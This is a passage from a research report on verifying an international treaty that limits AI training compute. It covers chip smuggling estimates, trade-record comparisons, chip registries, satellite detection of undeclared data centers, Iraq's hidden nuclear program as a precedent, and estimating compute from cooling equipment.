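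China's production is small by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Because China depends on imports, an inspecting party that knows how many memory chips and chipmaking machines it has bought abroad can set an upper limit on how many AI processors its factories could have finished. The limit gets looser as China learns to make these chips and machines itself. For now, the 90% range for domestic production is 540,000 H100-equivalents wide, which is more than the roughly 320,000 needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

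An American declaration would be harder to check than a Chinese one. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design AI chips in the United States, so the government being inspected would control the sellers' records. It would not control Taiwan's packaging and customs records, but Beijing might not accept those as independent because Taiwan depends on the United States for its security. Those records will also cover less of the chip supply if American factories take over more of the packaging.

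Google's chip count can barely be checked against a seller's records, because Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with help from the chip company Broadcom, and keeps many of them for its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and that TPUs made up almost 4 million of them. The TPU estimate ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million, a gap wide enough to contain four clusters of 320,000 H100-equivalents each.

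Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That is more than ChinaTalk counts in all of China. The capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter is doubling about every nine months, so an analyst who always undercounts by 5% will miss about two and a half times as many new chips each year as the year before.

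### Comparing two countries' trade records

Customs services record a legal shipment both where it leaves and where it arrives. Analysts call the two sets of records *mirror trade data*, and a large gap between them is a reason to look for smuggling or false paperwork.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

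Chinese customs recorded these servers. Only the exporters had a reason to hide them, because US law restricts the chips but selling them inside China is legal. Under a treaty that limited China's chips, Chinese customs would have a motive to leave servers out, and the inspecting party would need honest records from Malaysia or Taiwan. If officials in both the exporting and importing countries falsified a shipment in the same way, comparing their records would not reveal it.

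A gap can also have innocent causes. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags* that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. If a Taiwanese server travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. This is one reason China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. The Malaysian gap could arise the same way if a Malaysian factory assembled servers and sold them through Hong Kong. Importers also usually include freight and insurance in the value, but that could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference.

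The customs category for servers also complicates the count, because it includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices help to distinguish these from AI servers. Nanos and colleagues, of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, divided the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments by the number of units and got $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. They value these suspect shipments at about $11 billion or more for 2026. The prices are persuasive evidence for that year but weaker evidence for the 2024–25 gap, because the average price jumped only in 2026.

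A third country's records can show part of the route. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Malaysia was building data centers, so many of these machines may have stayed there. An analyst could test that by drawing up a chip balance for Malaysia and checking whether its data centers could hold the difference.

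The comparison fails when both countries accept a false label. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment was going from one Asian country to another. If both countries' customs services had accepted the label, neither would have recorded a server, and their server figures would have matched. Malaysia had required permits for exports of advanced US AI chips since July 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reported, but a permit rule only affects goods that the exporter describes honestly or that an official opens.

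### Estimating the smuggled chips

No one has a full record of smuggled chips, so analysts extrapolate from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One starts with chips diverted from the legal supply chain. Allegations from indictments and news investigations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost 90% of that total. The US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for another 111,000.

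Epoch AI then discounts the list, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and its count of the Megaspeed chips goes as low as zero. It also applies a general accuracy factor of about 80%. To account for undiscovered cases, it divides by the share of smuggling that has come to light. It assumes this share is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, though a note in the same report gives the range as 10% to 60%. A computer simulation repeatedly draws random values for all of these inputs and collects the results.

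A calculation by hand shows how much the estimate of smuggled chips depends on the detection rate. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest come to about 191,000 H100-equivalents, and multiplying by 80% gives 153,000. If investigators have found a quarter of the smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. If they have found 80%, it is 190,000, and if they have found 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's simulation for this route gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about the detection rate alone can account for almost the whole range.

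Epoch AI bases that guess on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it estimates detection rates of 25% and 33%. It argues that investigators should detect chip smuggling more often than smuggling of some other contraband, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. This is reasonable for commercial smugglers who buy from American companies, but a government's own purchasing agents might be harder to catch because police in their country would protect them.

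The resale estimate starts with dealers inside China who advertise restricted chips. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found roughly 70 to 100 such dealers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and adds a share for buyers who use no dealer. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This evidence exists only because dealers need to find customers, and a state that bought chips for its own secret cluster would not advertise them.

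Epoch AI averages the simulated results from both routes, giving more weight to diversion, which makes the combined range narrower than either route's own range. This narrowing is partly a product of the method, since the routes share some cases and are not fully independent measurements.

The other public estimates are lower but compatible. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

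| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024, adding its own simulation only for 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. One indictment can also change the estimates substantially. News of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that smugglers carried more of the newest chips.

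SemiAnalysis gives a larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, that would be roughly 1.1 million H100s. The figure may well include chips that arrived in 2026, and it is hard for outsiders to check because the firm sells the data behind it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Chinese AI models contain traces of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. Such traces could show that a developer used restricted chips, but not how many or whether the chips were in China, since the developer could have rented them abroad.

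Tracing individual shipments gives much firmer evidence, but of much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Together, the shipments and purchases are worth less than 1% of the alleged Supermicro diversion. The university purchases appeared in Chinese government records, which the government could stop publishing at any time.

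The Malaysian trade gap falls between these extremes. If the whole $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of servers as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst should not add that to Epoch AI's 660,000, because both figures may include some of the same servers.

### A small balance for one company

When someone can count the chips at a company's sites, that count can be compared with the company's imports. Megaspeed, for example, was founded in 2023 and became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia then cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 chips across the company's sites.

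Megaspeed makes no chips, and hardly any of its chips could have worn out in so short a time. It imported 136,000 chips and 86,000 were found, so 50,000, or 37% of its imports, are unaccounted for. Epoch AI thinks most of these were Blackwells and converts them into about 111,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization.

The missing chips may have gone to China, but they could also have been in warehouses, on their way to a site or with a lawful buyer. Megaspeed has said it complies with US export controls. C4ADS found that some of the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate further but does not show where the chips are.

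This is close to the best case for a chip balance, with one main supplier, a short history and a seller who could visit the sites. Even so, it gives only a number of missing chips and several possible explanations. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the company buying the servers had nowhere near enough space to store or use them. An inspecting party could check any large buyer the same way, by comparing its purchases with its building space and power supply.

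### Chips with a known owner

A chip balance for one country is easier to trust if the analyst can also account for chips elsewhere. Epoch AI traces about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025 to identified companies or to Chinese customers as a group. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the total, and Chinese customers held just over 5% before Epoch AI added smuggled chips.

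The remaining 4.5 million chips are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI includes dozens of smaller cloud companies in this group, such as the well-known CoreWeave, which had 850 megawatts of data center capacity. The group also includes government-supported projects outside the United States. An inspecting party would find it hard to notice a few hundred thousand diverted chips in a group this large. Epoch AI's ownership data also don't record where chips are located. Microsoft's, for example, may be in Ireland or Japan.

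Honest mistakes can be as large as the violations an inspector is looking for. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in how it had subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the group of other owners. The data were public and nobody had hidden anything, but the error had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

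### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would replace much of this estimation with a list. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number, and buyers and sellers would report each later transfer until an inspector confirmed that the chip had been destroyed. If a chip went missing, the registry would identify its last known owner, who could be questioned. Mislabeling an H200 as an H20 would no longer work, because the manufacturer's entry would list the chip's type.

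Inspectors could check a random sample of entries instead of all of them. If a tenth of the chips that a site lists are somewhere else, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the sample has to be about 300 for a similar chance. The host government must not know in advance which serial numbers the inspectors will ask for, or it could bring those chips back for the visit.

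Location checks could show where a registered chip is between inspections. CSET compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways for chips to report their position. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says only physical inspections and *ping-based location verification* are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the ping-based method.

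The ping-based method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. If the response arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server. The operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but it cannot make the signal travel faster. It could still make the chip seem closer by copying the secret key that identifies it onto a device near the server, so the key has to be very hard to extract.

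CSET designed its comparison for US export controls, where the regulator can make a chip company cooperate and can investigate when a chip doesn't respond. Under a treaty, a host government could block the signals, or keep a whole cluster off the internet and cite security. The inspecting party would then have to send people to find the chips. Neither a registry nor a ping would cover the millions of chips sold before the rules began, unless their owners registered them. Huawei's chips would be covered only if China agreed to put the same system into them.

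## Finding data centers that were not declared

A chip balance can show that chips are missing from a declaration, but not where they are. To find them, an inspecting party has to search the country for data centers and compare the results with the declared list. Nobody has publicly tested such a search against a government that was hiding AI chips. The best evidence comes from researchers who map data centers that are mostly not hidden, and from Iraq, which hid large uranium enrichment plants until 1991.

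### Gathering candidate sites

Searching a whole country by satellite is slow and expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The United States and China each cover about 9.5 million square kilometers, so imaging either country once would cost at least $140 million. A government with its own satellites would save that money, but its analysts would still have to search the images. The study concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because the buildings can look too generic.

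Analysts therefore start with written clues. Epoch AI maintains a public database of the world's largest AI sites, the Frontier Data Centers hub. Its *Methodology* describes how staff find them by reading company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts, and by using AI tools to search local governments' permit records. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American developer normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the number of buildings.

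A host government can interfere with most of these sources, for example by taking permits offline or keeping a site out of the newspapers. Baker and colleagues suggest adding the records of data center suppliers, because a data center needs many specialized components besides AI chips. Like foreign chip sellers, foreign makers of chillers and large transformers keep records that the host government can't edit. A purchase of cooling equipment that matches no known building would be a good reason to search for an undeclared data center.

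Written clues make satellite images much more useful by narrowing the area to search. Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, which reduced the search area to about 2,000 square kilometers. They looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the large buildings there, and found that the buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

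Finding one data center can also lead to others, since they tend to cluster where electricity is plentiful. The same analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

### Recognizing a data center from above

A data center resembles a warehouse, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators are rectangular units in a neat row, without fans. The substation connects the site to the electricity grid, and in the United States it looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

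The image resolution analysts need depends on what they are looking for. Each pixel in the free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites covers a square ten meters on a side, which is enough to notice cleared land or a new roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which analysts usually have to buy.

These features vary between countries and companies. In China, a rectangular building often covers the substation, though cables still come out of the building. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so an analyst who insisted on seeing fans would miss it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

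Correctly identifying a building as a data center still does not show what kind of computing it does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Cryptocurrency mines can also be mistaken for AI data centers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each. A search that found every large computing site would therefore find many that the treaty does not cover.

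Infrared images can help show whether a building is in use, because a working data center stays at a fairly steady temperature day and night. SatVu's commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful details of buildings to be visible at that resolution but leaves testing this to future research.

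Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. However, they need permission to fly over a country, and a government hiding a data center can refuse it. Satellites need no permission, so they are a more dependable source of independent evidence.

### Dating the construction and comparing the lists

Construction is the easiest phase to observe. Workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, close the roof, and install the cooling and power equipment. A series of images can show roughly when each stage began. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracked would take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of facility power. An inspecting party that took one image a month would have at least a dozen chances to notice such a project,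 or fewer if clouds obscured some of the images.

A developer who uses an existing building gives much less warning. xAI put its Colossus cluster in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, so observers had no new hall to watch going up. The equipment outside still changed a great deal, and images from October 2025 show cooling towers, chillers, gas turbines and three substations around the building.

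The Federation of American Scientists compared the company Khazna's announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images of the site. In October 2024, Khazna announced the 100 MW facility and said that work had begun. An image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the schedule also slipped. Khazna had promised to have the data center running by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

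Khazna's false date made the project look more advanced than it was, probably for publicity. A government hiding a training run would want a site to look less advanced, so it might declare a working data center unfinished. The same satellite images could expose that if the supposedly unfinished work was outdoors. Once the roof is closed and the chillers are in place, they cannot show whether the chips have arrived.

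Images of the Ajman site also show that a data center can be hard to identify early in construction. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but nothing that identifies the project as a data center. An analyst would have had to mark the location and check it again later.

After the search, the analyst compares each site's location, approximate size and earliest possible starting date with the declaration. Dates can clear a government as well as incriminate it, since a building that had no cooling equipment until August cannot have hosted a large training run in June. A site missing from the declaration needs further investigation, but may turn out to be an ordinary data center or an empty shell. Undeclared chips could also be in an extra hall at a declared site. Images taken during construction can help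 analysts check for this, because the foundations sometimes show how many rows of servers the builders planned.

The Colossus site is a real example of checking a count against an official limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines the authorities had approved by then. The count was persuasive because the permit specified a number and the turbines were outdoors. AI chips are indoors, so an inspecting party would have to infer their number from the power and cooling equipment.

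### How much of the world's computing researchers have located

Epoch AI's data center hub started in November 2025 with 13 large sites, all in the United States. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received worldwide, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The hub now lists 96 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of about 157 megawatts each.

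Tripling the coverage in 13 months with public sources is impressive, but the 46% figure doesn't measure the chance that a search would find a hidden data center. Epoch AI mostly lists the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024, so it may know about data centers that it doesn't list. But many of the listed sites were easy to find because their owners had announced them or applied for permits.

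The wide range comes from comparing an estimate of the computing power at the listed sites with an estimate of the total that chip companies have sold. Even if the hub covered 79% of that total, more than 4 million H100-equivalents would be at sites it does not list. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power, and that some are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases.

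Coverage is also uneven between countries. Most sites in the hub are American, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to improve the balance. Epoch AI publishes no separate figure for China. The physical features are visible in satellite images there too, and the Federation of American Scientists includes one of Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei. But an analyst searching China would have fewer public permits to use, so 46% would be a poor guide to the likely result.

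### How small a site can be

Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, so their ability to find a data center depends on how much power it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible equipment changes as a data center shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and gets rid of the heat through arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but it needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings, so an analyst who sees an array of them beside a small building has good reason to be suspicious.

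A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers and can instead use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and much harder to detect below that.

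The table combines their description with the formula for training runs, at 40% utilization.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
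| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

Satellite search is thus a useful check on a ban at 10^27 FLOP, because a single site that could break it within a year would be far above the 10 MW limit. It is nearly useless for a ban at 10^24, which a site with no distinctive equipment could break in ten months. A ban at 10^25 falls in between. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach that total in a month, but a much harder-to-find site of 1,000 would need less than a year. (A government could also split a larger run among several small sites.)

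Even if the limit stays at 10 MW, the amount of computing that fits under it will probably grow as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 MW of IT power. At that ratio, 10 MW would support more than 12,000 H100-equivalents.

The 10 MW figure rests on a single test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

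Four sites are too few to show that small data centers cannot be detected. A classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The strength of the evidence from the perfect score on larger sites depends on how many there were, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not report. If there were 10, the classifier could still miss up to 26% of such sites, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 the limit would be 14%, and with 100 it would be 3%.

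The sample has a more basic weakness, because Clymer could only test the program on data centers he already knew about, which are less likely to be disguised than the ones an inspecting party needs to find. Analysts would also have to examine false alarms. If a country has a million large buildings and a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, there would be 1,000 of them. That is about as many as all the data centers above 10 MW in the world, which a 2023 estimate puts at between 335 and 1,325. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection as still mostly conceptual, partly for this reason.

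The missed sites show why the exact limit matters. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the 3.2 MW site could have held enough chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Even a 0.5 MW site could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two months. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

They are more cautious about deliberate concealment. If a government actively hides its data centers, they think nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their rough upper limit on a hidden cluster is on the order of a million chips, which is how many they think would remain after analysts had traced as many as possible to an owner. A million is three times the number needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. They say that concealment needs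 much more research, so the range of 10,000 to 100,000 is a judgment rather than a measured result.

### What outsiders missed in Iraq

An analyst can have a clear picture of a building and still not know what it is for. Iraq's nuclear program is a well-documented example. Before 1991, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium, raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Its most advanced method, electromagnetic isotope separation, used machines called calutrons, whose huge magnets bend beams of uranium so that the lighter and heavier isotopes land in different places.

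Calutrons need large buildings and a lot of electricity. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies had always assumed that satellites and electronic surveillance would reveal such a project early. The United States and Russia also didn't expect anyone to try it. The United States had abandoned calutrons after using them in the Second World War, so experts considered them obsolete.

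The main calutron site was at Tarmiya, 30 kilometers northwest of Baghdad. Iraq designed it for 90 separators and had eight running in September 1990. The Federation of American Scientists describes the site as having no security fence and no visible electrical capacity. Inspectors discovered only later that an underground 30-kilovolt cable supplied it from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away, so analysts looking for power lines at the site would not have seen any.

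The substation's full power could have run a data center with about 107,000 H100s, including their cooling. A missing substation is therefore weak evidence that a building is harmless, even at the upper end of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. But a data center of that size would also have to get rid of its heat, and Tarmiya was using only a small part of its planned equipment when the war interrupted it.

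Rashdiya, outside Baghdad, was Iraq's main site for enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Rashdiya Site* (2003) notes that nobody outside Iraq had discovered its purpose before the 1991 Gulf War, so the allies did not bomb it. The allies knew about the nuclear site at Furat, but a Pentagon spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) that they did not bomb it because they took it for a general industrial plant.

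Regular inspections had not exposed the program either. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had visited the research center at Tuwaitha for years to check Iraq's declared reactor fuel. The secret work went on in other buildings. Physics Today (1992) lists experiments with calutrons, centrifuges and plutonium production among the work Iraq did at Tuwaitha.

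On January 16, 1991, the day before the bombing of Iraq began, the American target list contained only two nuclear sites. United Nations inspectors eventually uncovered more than 20, including 16 they described as main facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Much of this was a failure of interpretation that sharper satellite images alone would not have fixed.

The breakthrough came from an Iraqi defector and from inspectors inside Iraq. After the war, the defector told American officials about the calutrons. American satellites photographed Iraqis moving large disk-shaped objects, which analysts understood once they knew what to look for. In the summer of 1991, a team led by the American inspector David Kay found the calutrons at Fallujah (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Inspectors examined parts that included the huge magnet poles pictured in the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraq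 admitted to the enrichment program that July.

Iraq had just lost a war, and the UN Security Council had given the inspectors unusually broad powers. Iraqi officials still obstructed them repeatedly, and some visits were inconclusive. At one suspect site, the IAEA Bulletin reports, a team found no surprises but also no positive evidence of what the site had been used for. Inspectors under an AI treaty would probably have fewer powers.

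Analysts have far more satellite images than they did in 1990, and they know what an ordinary AI data center looks like. That knowledge could mislead them if a government built an unusual one. An inspecting party could therefore keep a list of large buildings whose purpose it cannot explain, including those without fans or substations, and re-examine them whenever a witness or purchase record provides a new clue.

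### Underwater, underground and disguised sites

Governments could put data centers where satellites cannot see them, such as on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents there. It finds this technically possible but unlikely, because only a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed would have a reason to try.

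Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large AI cluster on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians on land can replace a faulty cable or clean a connector, but on the seabed they would have to raise the whole capsule. The cluster would also need 150 to 200 MW, whereas the Chinese company Highlander's offshore data center near Shanghai, which is only partly underwater, was using 2.3 MW in May 2026.

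An underwater data center would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Building its capsules takes shipyard skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can build. About 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify one that has stopped doing so. An inspecting party could therefore watch a small number of shipyards and ships. This would not reveal a cable that a government laid before monitoring began, or one that looked like part of an ordinary commercial project.

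Detecting an underwater site after it starts running would be much harder. Teague and colleagues think thermal satellites are unlikely to notice the waste heat outside shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometers, and most of that area would be inside the host government's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequencies. A treaty could allow microphones or underwater survey vehicles in agreed areas, and a government that refused them would attract suspicion.

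Teague and colleagues consider underground data centers and those that look like ordinary industrial buildings more likely than underwater ones. Technicians can easily reach the equipment at both, and building them attracts less attention than a fleet of specialized ships. But once they are running, both may be easier to detect than an underwater site. No public test has measured how reliably anyone could find either kind.

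Intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using them to look for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a government can suppress the signs these methods rely on, and do not estimate how small a site the methods could find. If a treaty also tracked every new chip, the search would matter mainly at the start, because a hidden site could contain only chips made before the treaty.

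A tip about an underground site is hard to check from a distance. In February 1992, the IAEA's tenth inspection team in Iraq visited a state establishment in Salah al-Din province where the UN suspected there was an underground reactor. The team's report describes a detailed inspection of the site and the area around it (United Nations, 1992). Such a visit requires either the host government's consent or a treaty right of access.

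## Estimating computing capacity from electricity and heat

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Once analysts have found a data center, they can estimate how much power its computers can use from the cooling equipment outside, and then estimate how many chips the computers contain from the power. The power estimate is usually right to within a factor of about 1.4. The chip estimate can be much further off, because new chips do several times as much computing per watt as old ones.

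### From cooling units to chips

*IT power* is the electricity used by the computers alone, and *facility power* is what the whole site uses, including cooling. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's cooling capacity depends closely on its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. An analyst can determine all of these from a sharp satellite image and then apply three formulas.

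**IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead**

**Facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

**H100-equivalents = IT power ÷ power per H100-equivalent**

The *cooling overhead* accounts for the heat that cooling units also remove from power supplies and lighting, which puts their total capacity between IT power and facility power. *Peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. An analyst who starts from facility power, for example the size of a grid connection, can divide by about 1.3 to estimate IT power.

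The power per H100-equivalent has to include the servers and network switches as well as the chip. According to Teague and colleagues, 100,000 H100s use about 70 MW by themselves but about 150 MW with the rest of their servers and the switches, or 1.5 kW each. Nvidia's newer GB200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 and needs about 2.2 kW, or 0.86 kW per H100-equivalent.

Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, is a good test of the formulas because xAI later published the figure they estimate. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 2025 and estimates their capacity at 200 MW. The table shows the remaining steps, starting from that capacity. The low and high columns assume that the chillers' true capacity is half or double the estimate, the largest error Epoch AI considers possible.

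| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity of 121 chillers | 100 MW | 200 MW | 400 MW |
| Cooling overhead | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| IT power | 71 MW | 167 MW | 400 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.5 kW (H100) | 0.86 kW (GB200) | 0.86 kW (GB200) |
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 48,000 | 194,000 | 465,000 |

The highest result is almost ten times the lowest, though every error would have to be in the same direction to reach either extreme. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, disclosed in a stock market filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of power for their servers. Epoch AI converts this to 239 MW of IT power and 278,000 H100-equivalents, so the middle estimate was 30% too low. Part of the gap may be equipment xAI added between the September image and the start of operations in October.

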